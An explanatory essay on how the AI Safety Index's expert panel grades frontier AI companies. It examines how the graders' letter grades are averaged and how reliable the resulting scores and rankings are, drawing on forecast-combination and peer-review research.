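# Combining expert judgments of AI company safety when the experts know different things

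## How do expert panels grade AI companies on safety?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, which could cause harm by, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Most of what the companies do to prevent such harm is not public, so outsiders have to infer it from published documents, press reports and the behaviour of the products. Several groups outside the industry do this and grade the companies on what they find. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes a way to grade companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks, gives five main reasons for grading. One is that grading may reveal weaknesses a company can then fix. Another is that concern for its reputation may lead a company to improve, either because it received a poor grade or because it wants to look like a leader.

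The AI Safety Index is a report card of this kind. Its publisher is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, AI above all. The institute's staff collect the evidence but do not set the grades. They hand the evidence to a panel of outside experts, mostly professors of computer science and specialists in AI policy, who grade each company from A+ to F. The fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026. The editions have differed in the number of companies, of graders (the panel members who assign grades) and of indicators (the separate practices and results that the graders look at):

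- December 2024: 6 companies, 42 indicators, 7 graders
- July 2025: 7 companies, 33 indicators, 6 graders
- December 2025: 8 companies, 35 indicators, 8 graders
- July 2026: 9 companies, 37 indicators, 7 graders

A company's grades are therefore not strictly comparable between editions, because the indicators and some of the graders change. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included an assessment of companies' safety plans by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. From the winter edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) on, the institute has used SaferAI's list of indicators but left all the scoring to the panel.

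### From evidence to a letter

The 37 indicators of 2026 fall into six groups, called domains, and each domain gets its own grade:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): does the company test its models for dangerous abilities, and does it let outsiders test them?
- Current Harms (9): scores on public safety tests, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military work.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the documents in which a company sets danger thresholds and promises what it will do on reaching them.
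- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): what the company publishes about its models, which voluntary codes it has signed and how it lobbies.

Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing concern a company's dealings with the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose marks for rejecting the institute's policy views.

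The institute chose the companies by consulting a public leaderboard of AI models, checking who was still investing at the frontier, and making sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: research papers, policy documents, news reports, and the "system cards" in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. In April, the institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps on topics such as whistleblowing policies and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

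Staff arranged all this into grading sheets, one set per domain. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it, any relevant laws, and a table with a column for every company. The amount of material varies widely by company. In the table on outside testing before release, OpenAI's column runs to two pages and covers who tested GPT-5.5, for how long, with what access, who was paid, and who may publish. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only "No public mention". The sheets also give background on Chinese regulation. Chinese firms work under binding rules and official standards, while American firms tend to make voluntary promises, so a grader used to the American pattern could misread a Chinese firm's lack of public statements.

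Using the sheets, a grader gives each company one letter grade per domain and may add a short justification. The Future of Life Institute supplies a description of each letter. In Risk Assessment, an A calls for "Comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" with strong independent review, and an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". These are absolute standards, so in principle every company could fail. Each description can also combine several criteria. A company with excellent tests whose results no outsider has checked matches neither the A nor the C, so the grader has to decide whether test quality or independent review matters more.

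The institute deliberately sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, leaving each grader to decide how much each one matters. The instructions therefore allow one grader to regard it as decisive that no company ran a human uplift trial (an experiment measuring how much a model helps people do harm) on its current flagship model, and another to care more about the breadth of testing for cyberattacks.

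Each letter grade corresponds to a number on the scale American universities use: A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to D− at 0.7 and F at 0. A company's score in each domain is the average of the graders' numbers, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic's domain scores were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, which average 2.13, a C. Each domain counts equally, so the four indicators of Existential Safety together carry as much weight in the 2026 result as the ten of Information Sharing.

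The overall results for July 2026 were these:

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades are consistent with rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is graded C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B− (2.7). A small drop in score can therefore lower the letter grade. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI had 2.31 and a C+ in the winter edition. In July 2026, OpenAI had 2.28 and a C. (One passage of the 2026 report prints a C+ beside the 2.28, but the C in the table fits the scale.) Readers who see only the letters would learn that OpenAI got worse, but not that its score fell by only 0.03 points.

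An overall grade also combines very different domain grades. Anthropic, for example, earned a B+ for Information Sharing but a D+ for Existential Safety. OpenAI also earned a D+ for Existential Safety, and no company scored higher. Six of the nine companies failed that domain.

Mistral, which ranked last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalises open-source developers. Mistral's models are open-weight, so customers can download them, modify them and add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit for indicators such as protecting a model's safeguards against retraining, where a downloadable model starts at a disadvantage. But it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, or why its average on HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of safety tests, was the lowest of the eight companies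 with a score (0.67, against 0.96 for Anthropic and 0.98 for Alibaba Cloud).

### Who grades which domain

The seven graders do not all grade every domain. The Future of Life Institute says that experts "were assigned domains relevant to their area of expertise", and both 2025 editions contain the same wording. This suggests that someone, presumably the institute, matched graders to domains. None of the three reports explains how the matching worked or whether a grader could turn a domain down.

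The procedure for the first edition, in 2024, was looser, and the Future of Life Institute gave more detail about who graded which domains. The institute picked one subset of the panel to grade Existential Safety and another to grade Current Harms. It invited everyone to grade the other four domains, and some graders kept to the ones they knew best. It is unclear whether graders can still choose among domains.

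Assignment determines whose grades enter an average, which may rest on as few as three or four people. In 2026 every panel member received the complete set of sheets, regardless of assignment. The graders appear to be volunteers. The web page for the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), describes them that way and says that the institute looked to academia more than to industry to limit conflicts of interest. For the winter 2025 edition, graders with other jobs had ten days, from November 10 to 20, to judge eight companies on about seventy pages of evidence.

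### Grading without a panel

A single analyst can also produce a scorecard without a panel. Zach Stein-Perlman did this with AI Lab Watch, a website that lists actions companies could take to reduce extreme risks and scores each company on them. He grouped the actions into categories and weighted both by importance. Readers can see and dispute these weights, whereas the Index's graders don't state theirs. But with only one analyst, every blind spot affects the score. Announcing a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing. A one-person project also stops when that person does, and as of July 2026 the site had not been updated since September 2025.

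An organisation can have its own staff rate companies, as SaferAI does for published safety frameworks. SaferAI's staff look at how a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds for them and reduces them, and at who inside the company is responsible. Staff who apply one scheme to every company all year can go deeper than outside experts working in their spare time, and they can settle differences of interpretation among themselves before publishing. But SaferAI's ratings cover only about one of the Index's six domains.

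The panel, the lone analyst and the rating staff all depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. An auditor with inside access would depend on this less, because they could read internal documents, question employees and examine systems before the public sees them. Companies already allow part of this when they let outside groups test a model before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest such arrangement lasted between two and three weeks, and that testers could use a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The terms of access can limit testers' independence. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from the period before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own system card. It also offers to pay testers, though some decline. These arrangements test only the model, and a fuller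 audit would be needed to assess whether the company's management would hold back a dangerous product. The 2026 panel found that almost no company obtains an independent review even of its safety evaluations. Illinois has since passed a law, SB 315, that provides for independent audits.

### Four terms

*Aggregation* is any rule for turning several people's judgments into one. If four graders give a company B, B−, C+ and C for its safety framework, the Index converts these grades to 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0 and averages them to 2.5, which rounds down to a C+. A different rule, such as counting one grader twice because she has written safety frameworks herself, could give a different letter from the same four grades.

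*Domain competence* is how accurately a person judges matters in one domain. A specialist in employment law may quickly see that a whistleblowing policy leaves a dismissed employee without protection, but be unable to tell a demanding test of hacking ability from an easy one. Her competence is high in Governance & Accountability and low in Risk Assessment. Fame is a poor guide to competence in a given domain, because people usually become famous for their work in one field.

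*Reliability* is how closely a second, similar panel's results would match the first's. Suppose seven other experts had read the same sheets in June 2026. If they had also scored Meta at about 1.3, the score would look reliable. If they had scored it at 2.0, Meta's D+ would have depended a good deal on who was on the panel.

*Validity* is how closely the results track what they are meant to measure, here actual safety practice. If two companies run identical tests but only one publishes a report, any panel working from public evidence will grade the other company lower. The grades would be reliable, because different panels would agree, but wrong as a measure of testing. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

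### What each expert can see

To grade Risk Assessment in 2026, an expert has to interpret sheets that cover OpenAI's result on 350 virology questions, its model's attacks on 15 simulated computer networks, and Anthropic's argument that its own model is not close to replacing senior researchers. A cybersecurity expert can judge whether breaking into a simulated network means much for a real one, and can interpret Anthropic's admission that the latest models have nearly exhausted one common type of hacking test. An expert on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, can judge whether reading a model's written reasoning would reveal a plan to deceive. A lawyer can spot when a company presents a California legal requirement as a voluntary promise. Each of the three is closer to an educated reader than to an expert on the material the other two know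 best.

Assigning graders to domains helps only partly, because a single domain can include virology, hacking and automated research, and a grader still has to give it one letter grade. The seven biographies in the 2026 report cover machine learning, alignment, AI ethics, advocacy and international governance, but none names biology or cybersecurity as the grader's own field. Some graders will base their grades on close knowledge of the evidence and others on a general impression, and the domain average counts these grades equally. Readers cannot tell them apart because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

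## What does a plain average assume about the graders?

How much harm it does to count a specialist's grade and a generalist's equally depends on how the graders go wrong. For one company in one domain, write each grader's grade as

grade = true quality − severity + error

True quality is the grade that someone who knew everything about the company would give under the Index's letter descriptions. This assumes for now that there is only one such grade. Severity is the grader's steady tendency to grade lower than others on the same evidence. A strict professor who takes 0.3 points off every company has a severity of 0.3, and a lenient one has a negative severity. Error is everything else that raises or lowers this grade, such as a misread test result or a gap in the grader's knowledge.

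Averaging does not remove the graders' severity. If the same people grade every company in a domain, their average severity lowers all the scores by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, but the letter grades change. This matters on an absolute scale, where a strict panel can fail a company that a lenient one would pass. Severity is a bigger problem when graders cover different domains. Averaging does partly cancel the graders' errors if they make different ones.

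### Errors that graders share

Let s be the standard deviation of one grader's error, which is roughly its typical size. If s is 0.8, about two grades in three fall within 0.8 points of the truth, or between two and three steps on the letter scale. Let r be the correlation between two graders' errors: 0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together. The variance of a sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for every pair. With n graders there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) pair terms of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², so

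variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Seven graders with independent errors would bring the standard deviation down from 0.8 to 0.30. If r is 0.3, they only bring it down to about 0.51. As n grows, the variance approaches rs², so no number of graders can push the standard deviation below 0.44. Most of the benefit comes early: three graders reach 0.58, and going from seven to twenty gains only another 0.04. (These values of s and r are illustrations. Estimating the real ones would take the individual grades, which are confidential.)

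Research on human judges fits this pattern fairly well. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 works, cites one study in which the first two or three judges brought most of the improvement. Another study recommended using between six and twenty judges, with more judges the more they differed.

The Index's graders are likely to share errors because they all read the same sheets. If a company exaggerates its testing in a system card, it may mislead all seven. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, models this problem by having each forecaster combine one public signal with one private signal. Averaging the forecasts cancels much of the private error but none of the public error, which is the same in every forecast. If there are seven forecasters and every signal has an error variance of 1, each forecast has an error variance of 0.50 and their average has 0.29. Someone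 who could see all eight signals and weight them equally would get 0.125. The plain average does worse because it gives the public signal too much weight relative to the private ones.

In the Index, the sheets are the public signal and a specialist's own knowledge is the private one. Wallis's remedy is to move the average further away from what the public signal alone implies. If the sheets alone suggested a C and the panel averaged a C−, the corrected grade would be below C−. The Index can't currently make this correction because nobody produces a grade from the sheets alone. The improvement might also be small. Wallis reports that a related correction to published growth forecasts for 38 countries would have reduced the typical error by about 5%.

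### The best weights, if somebody knew them

Suppose errors are independent but some graders are more accurate than others. The variance of a weighted average is the sum of each grader's squared weight times her error variance. Adding a little weight to a grader raises this sum in proportion to her weight times her variance. At the best weights, moving a little weight from one grader to another can't reduce the sum, so weight times variance must be the same for everyone. Each grader's weight should therefore be proportional to 1/variance.

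If three graders have error standard deviations of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, their variances are 0.16, 0.64 and 0.64. The best weights are then in the ratio 4:1:1, or two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, and the weighted average has a standard deviation of 0.33. Equal weights give 0.40, the same as the best grader alone, so a plain average gains nothing from including the two weaker graders.

Some judgments are yes or no, such as whether a safety framework really commits a company to stop training at a stated threshold. If a grader is right with probability p, her vote should carry a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984. It follows from Bayes' rule. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and she is equally good at recognising both, her "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p). When votes are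 independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

By this rule, a grader who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the first should outvote five of the second but not six. A simple majority vote among one 90% grader and two 60% graders is right only 79% of the time, so the panel would do better to let the 90% grader decide alone.

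### Why equal weights are hard to beat

To use these formulas, somebody has to know how accurate each grader is. Suppose the organisers of the three-person panel know that one grader is much better than the others but not which one. If they give the weight of two thirds to one of the weaker graders, the standard deviation rises to 0.55, which is 0.15 higher than with equal weights. Giving that weight to the best grader would lower it by 0.07. Judged by average squared error, the unequal weighting is better than equal weights only if the organisers pick the right person more than 73% of the time.

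Giving the favoured grader a smaller extra weight is safer. With a weight of one half on that grader and one quarter on each of the others, the standard deviation is 0.35 if the choice is right and 0.46 if it is wrong. This improves on a plain average if the organisers are right more than 56% of the time, and it achieves most of the possible gain.

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they combined forecasts. Clemen found that simple combinations often did reasonably well compared with complex ones. In one competition on 1,001 economic time series, the plain average did better than the other combination method the organisers tried. Later writers called this the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory the optimal weights can't do worse than equal ones. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the result to errors in estimating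 the weights from limited data. This is clearest when the best weights are equal, because estimating them can then only make the combination worse. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) adds that estimated weights can make a combination biased even when every forecast in it is unbiased.

Estimation error can outweigh the gain from better weights only if that gain is small. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by Graham Elliott showing that the gain is often small. Wallis notes that competing economic forecasts tend to be about equally accurate.

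Correlated errors make the best weights harder to estimate. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, the best weight on the first is (σ₂² − σ₁₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂). *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) restates this formula. If two graders' errors have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8, the better grader should get 80% of the weight when the errors are independent and all of it when their correlation is 0.5. Above 0.5, the other grader's weight turns negative. A modest mistake about the correlation can therefore change the weights substantially. Clemen reports that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and Smith and Wallis also support leaving correlations out.

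The most relevant evidence for a panel of experts comes from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues used it to test several ways of combining forecasts, including weights based on past performance. Few methods beat the plain average for economic growth and unemployment, but the evidence of an improvement was stronger for inflation.

Frazier and colleagues found that the usual statistical tests are bad at detecting better weights, which is a reason not to read too much into results like these. In one of their simulations, the best weight on one forecast was 0.25, well away from an equal split. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected that equal weights were inferior less than half the time. Some studies that found no benefit from weighting may have been too small to detect it.

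Good weights could improve the Index more than they improve economic forecasts, because its graders probably differ more in accuracy within a domain than professional economists do when they forecast growth. But economists can check old forecasts against what happened, while the Index has no record of who graded correctly, so giving one person a large weight is risky. A small extra weight for, say, a biologist on virology tests looks much safer, since it helps as long as the organisers are right about who knows more somewhat more often than not.

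### Mean, median and trimmed mean

A single unusual grade can also distort an average. Suppose seven graders give a company B−, C+, C+, C, C, C− and F. The mean is 1.86, which rounds down to a C−. The median, the middle grade, is a C. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest grades, is 2.06, also a C. If the seventh grader had given a C instead of an F, the mean would have been 2.14, so that one grader lowered the company's score by 0.29 points. In a domain with only four graders, the same change would lower the score by half a point.

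The median limits how far one careless or hostile grader can move the result, but it ignores how far apart the other grades are. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of seven grades has a standard deviation about a fifth larger than that of the mean. The standard deviation of a trimmed mean falls between the two on a panel of seven. On a panel of three or four, a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom grades equals the median.

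None of these rules shows whether the odd grade is a mistake. The grader who gave the F may be the only one who realised that the company's hacking tests were too easy to reveal anything. The median would then ignore the best-informed grade on the panel, while the mean would give it a weight of one-seventh. A median makes sense if most of the panel understands the domain and an occasional grade is wildly off. If only one or two graders understand it, neither rule works well, and reading the panel's written justifications would help more than changing the formula.

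### Letters as numbers

Averaging letter grades requires assuming how far apart they are. On the Index's scale, neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, except D− and F, which are 0.7 apart. Moving a company from F to D− therefore counts about twice as much as moving it from D− to D. This may be reasonable, since an F in Risk Assessment means the company has no credible assessment. But American universities designed the scale for students, and nobody has shown that it fits safety practices.

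The choice of numbers for the letter grades can change a ranking. Suppose two graders give one company an A and an F, and another company a C and a C−. On the Index's scale, the first company ranks higher, 2.0 to 1.85. If an F counted as −1, the first company's average would fall to 1.5 and it would rank lower, even though the grades and their order hadn't changed. A median over an odd number of graders avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the letters.

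Fine distinctions between grades add to the doubt. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that graders may struggle to tell its six tiers apart, and the Index has thirteen.

Averaging the domains adds another assumption, that a good result in one makes up for a bad result in another. A stricter rule would give each company the score of its worst domain. Applied to the domain scores that the Future of Life Institute published in summer 2025, it changes the order:

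| Company | Average of six domains | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 0.67 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 0.77 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.00 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 0.33 |

Google DeepMind overtakes OpenAI, and Meta overtakes xAI. Which rule is better depends on how the domains relate to each other. Protecting users' privacy and protecting whistleblowers are both good in themselves, so adding their scores is reasonable. But publishing a detailed system card does not stop a company from losing control of a powerful model, and a reader worried about that will learn little from an average. The worst-domain rule, though, tends to pick out whichever domain the graders marked too harshly.

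### The weights inside each grade

The model so far assumes one true grade. Under the Index's rules there can be several, because each grader privately decides how much weight to give each indicator. Safety Frameworks has four indicators: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is responsible. Suppose two graders agree that a company deserves 3.0 on each of the first two and 1.0 on each of the last two. One weights all four equally and gets 2.0, a C. The other puts 40% on each of the last two and 10% on each of the first two, and gets 1.4, closest to a D+. Their grades differ only because of the weights, since they agree on every fact and neither is strict or careless.

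Averaging these two grades gives 1.7, as if the panel had given each of the first two indicators a weight of 17.5% and each of the last two a weight of 32.5%. Weighting the graders equally therefore does not weight the indicators equally. Nobody chose these indicator weights, and both they and the company's score would change if one of the graders left.

In summer 2025, the panel's scores for safety frameworks differed from SaferAI's, and the Future of Life Institute attributed the differences to "the weightings applied by our review panel". One grader said they had emphasised risk treatment and governance because without someone in charge "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". In Governance & Accountability, the panel gave lobbying a significant weight and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety laws. The 2026 report acknowledges "an inherent tension"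 between letting experts choose weights and keeping the grades consistent. The institute published no weights in 2025, so readers can't check whether the weights explain the differences from SaferAI's scores.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) measured this kind of disagreement in *Aggregate Confusion*, which compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. One agency could place a company in its top tenth while another rated it below average.

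Berg and colleagues separate three causes:

- Scope: one agency counts lobbying and another leaves it out.
- Measurement: both rate labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- Weight: both use the same measures but disagree about how much each one matters.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" sorts the rating agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculates each agency's score for each company in each category. It then uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce each agency's overall ratings. Differences in how the agencies measured the same category accounted for 56% of their disagreement, differences in which categories they included for 38%, and differences in how they weighted the categories for only 6%.

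That small figure for weight casts some doubt on the Future of Life Institute's explanation, but the comparison is loose. Index graders all receive the same list of indicators, which removes most differences of scope, but a grader who ignores an indicator gives it a weight of zero, and Berg and colleagues would count something similar as scope. Measurement can also differ, because the graders read the same paragraph about outside testing but each decides how good that testing was. Regression couldn't separate these causes in the Index even if the grades were public, because a grader judges only nine companies per domain and Information Sharing alone has ten indicators. To separate them, the graders would have to score each indicator and state their weights.

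Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in the others. After allowing for the company and the category, the agency's overall view of the company explained 15% of the variation in category scores. If Index graders do the same, their errors in different domains will be correlated, and averaging six domains will cancel less of the error than if the errors were independent. If each domain score has the standard deviation of 0.51 worked out earlier, the overall score would have a standard deviation of 0.21 with independent errors and 0.33 with a correlation of 0.3 between domains.

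## How far can a grade from a handful of people be trusted?

Outsiders don't know how much the Index's graders disagree, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Journals, research funders and conferences have been more open. They have compared reviewers' scores for decades, and a few have sent the same submissions to two separate panels to see whether they agreed. Their results suggest how much a company's score would change with different graders. That also depends on how many people graded each domain, which the Index does not disclose but which can be partly inferred from its published averages.

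### One grader and several

Suppose a panel grades many companies in one domain. The grades vary partly because the companies differ and partly because the graders disagree about the same company. Write C for the variance that comes from the companies and D for the variance that comes from disagreement. The *intraclass correlation* of a single grader's grades is

R = C / (C + D)

If graders always agreed, D would be 0 and R would be 1. If a company's grade depended only on who gave it, R would be 0. R is also the correlation to expect between two randomly chosen graders who grade the same companies.

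An average over k graders keeps all of C but shrinks D to D/k, so its reliability is C/(C + D/k). Multiplying top and bottom by k, and then dividing both by C + D, gives

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. It predicts how strongly the averages of two similar panels of k graders would correlate.

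Scientific journals are a good source of a realistic R for the formula because two or more reviewers usually judge each manuscript. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and estimated an average R of 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.40. So about a third of the variation in ratings came from the manuscripts and two thirds from disagreement between reviewers. With an R of 0.34, three graders have a reliability of 0.61, six have 0.76 and eight have 0.80. Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability, which six graders would just pass.

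The true figure may be lower than 0.34. Larger studies tended to find less agreement than small ones, and Bornmann and colleagues concluded that high estimates deserve less trust than low ones. Their average fell to 0.23 when they assumed every study was measuring the same value, which gives large studies more weight. With an average of 0.23, three graders would reach only 0.47, and eight would reach 0.70.

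### How many people graded each domain?

The panel had six members in summer 2025 and eight in winter 2025, but not everyone graded every domain, so the number of graders per domain has to be inferred. Every letter on the Index's scale is worth a whole number of tenths, such as 3.7 or 2.0, so the sum of the grades must be a whole number of tenths too. This rules out many possible numbers of graders.

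In summer 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.85 for Governance & Accountability. Two graders could produce this with a total of 3.7 (a C and a C−, say). Three could not, because totals of 5.5 and 5.6 give 1.83 and 1.87. In Existential Safety, Google DeepMind's 0.77 fits three graders with a total of 2.3 but not two, four or five. Doing this for every company's score leaves the following as the smallest possible numbers of graders:

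| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2 | 4 |
| Current Harms | 2 | 3 |
| Safety Frameworks | 2 | 6 |
| Existential Safety | 3 | 6 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2 | 5 |
| Information Sharing | 1 | 5 |

These numbers are minimums. Any multiple of a number that fits will also fit, so four or six people could have graded the summer domains that need only two. Six or seven graders would also fit the winter scores for Current Harms, and five, six or eight would fit those for Risk Assessment. Meta's winter score of 0.85 for Information Sharing doesn't fit with the rest of its row. It is impossible with five graders but possible with four, so perhaps one grader skipped Meta.

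For summer 2025, two graders is much more likely than four. Two graders would always produce multiples of 0.05, while four would produce scores like 1.43 or 2.18 about half the time. In the four domains where two graders are the minimum, all 24 scores above zero are multiples of 0.05. The institute might have rounded those scores to the nearest 0.05, but it evidently did not round that way in Existential Safety, where it published scores such as 0.67 and 0.23.

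If the minimums are right, a company's overall score in summer 2025 came from only 12 individual grades, compared with 29 in winter. In a domain with two graders, one of them could raise a company's score for that domain by half a point by giving a B instead of a C.

In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute calculated a domain score only if at least three panellists had submitted grades. The institute didn't mention a minimum in its summer 2025 report or in the methods text of the 2026 edition. It may still apply the rule, but readers can't check because the 2026 summary table gives the domain results only as letters, without the number of graders.

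### Close places in the ranking

Whether a difference between companies is large enough to trust depends on how much the graders disagree. We assume here that grades of the same company in the same domain have a standard deviation of 0.6, or about two steps on the letter scale. This figure excludes differences in strictness, which cancel when the same people grade every company.

The figure is an assumption, but some of the published averages support it. If three people graded Existential Safety in summer 2025, Meta's 0.33 can only have come from one D and two Fs, which have a standard deviation of 0.58. In the same domain, xAI's 0.23 must have come from one D− and two Fs, which have a standard deviation of 0.40. Both companies are close to the bottom of the scale, where grades have little room to differ, so graders could disagree more about the better companies.

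With five graders, the average grade for one domain has a standard deviation of 0.6/√5, or 0.27. Averaging six domains with independent errors reduces it to 0.27/√6, or 0.11. The difference between two companies then has a standard error of 0.11 × √2, or about 0.15, so the choice of graders would typically create a gap of about that size between two equally good companies.

In winter 2025 the companies ranked fourth to eighth were very close together:

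- xAI: 1.17
- Z.ai: 1.12
- Meta: 1.10
- DeepSeek: 1.02
- Alibaba Cloud: 0.98

The gap between the first and last of these is 0.19, barely more than one standard error. Five companies of equal quality would typically have a gap of about 0.25 between first and last because graders disagree. The scores therefore give no good reason to think these five companies differed, although four got a D and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. If nothing else were known about xAI and Z.ai, a second panel of the same size would put Z.ai ahead about 40% of the time.

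The gap above them is much more certain. Google DeepMind, in third place, scored 2.08, which is 0.91, or about six standard errors, above xAI. Anthropic's lead of 0.36 over OpenAI is a little more than two standard errors, so a second panel would probably confirm it. OpenAI's lead of 0.23 over Google DeepMind is less certain.

These estimates are probably optimistic. If errors in different domains have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 0.15 to 0.24, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is only one and a half standard errors. The summer 2025 scores are even less reliable, with only 12 grades per company. Their standard error would be about 0.26 even if errors in different domains were independent, and a different choice of graders could easily reverse OpenAI's lead of 0.34 over Google DeepMind.

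The same reasoning applies to changes over time. The Future of Life Institute's key findings for 2026 include Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Meta was only 0.07 behind xAI in winter, so the two were nearly tied. Meta's score then rose by 0.22, which could be partly luck. xAI's fell by 0.52, which is too much to explain by disagreement between graders alone. Six of the seven graders had also served on the winter panel, so a change of graders is not an obvious explanation either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were nearly tied for fifth place, at 0.88 and 0.87.

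OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell by 0.03, a fifth of a standard error. It needed another 0.02 to keep the grade. If five people graded each domain, raising one person's grade in one domain from a C to a C+ would add 0.06 to the domain score and 0.01 to the overall score. Two such changes among some thirty grades would have kept OpenAI at C+.

### Sending the same work to a second panel

Grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a close parallel to the Index, because small groups of specialists read long technical documents and condense them into a number. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process, recruiting 43 experienced reviewers to judge 25 real applications for cancer research. The reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments, and the estimated intraclass correlation was zero. An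 application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

The reviewers also disagreed about how to turn comments into scores. All had the same instructions, but those who listed the same number of strengths and weaknesses gave different ratings. Index graders face a similar problem when a company has published nothing. In 2026 some of them found "not much to evaluate" in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

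Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree with each other, but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Before discussion, alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. A score may therefore look reliable because a panel agrees on it after discussion, even though another panel would have reached a different one.

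*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2020) used a larger sample, with 412 scientists reviewing 48 proposals for the NIH's standard research grant. The estimated reliability was about 0.2 with three reviewers and about 0.5 with twelve. Both figures imply an R of only 0.08 for a single reviewer. At that level, it would take 36 reviewers to reach 0.75.

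*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) argues that results like Pier's do not show that reviewing is arbitrary, because R also falls when the proposals are similar in quality. Suppose that C is 0.4 and D is 0.6 across all the proposals a funder receives, so R is 0.4. If a researcher keeps only the best proposals, which are nearly equal in quality, C might fall to 0.04. D stays at 0.6, so R falls to 0.06, even though the reviewers are no worse at their job.

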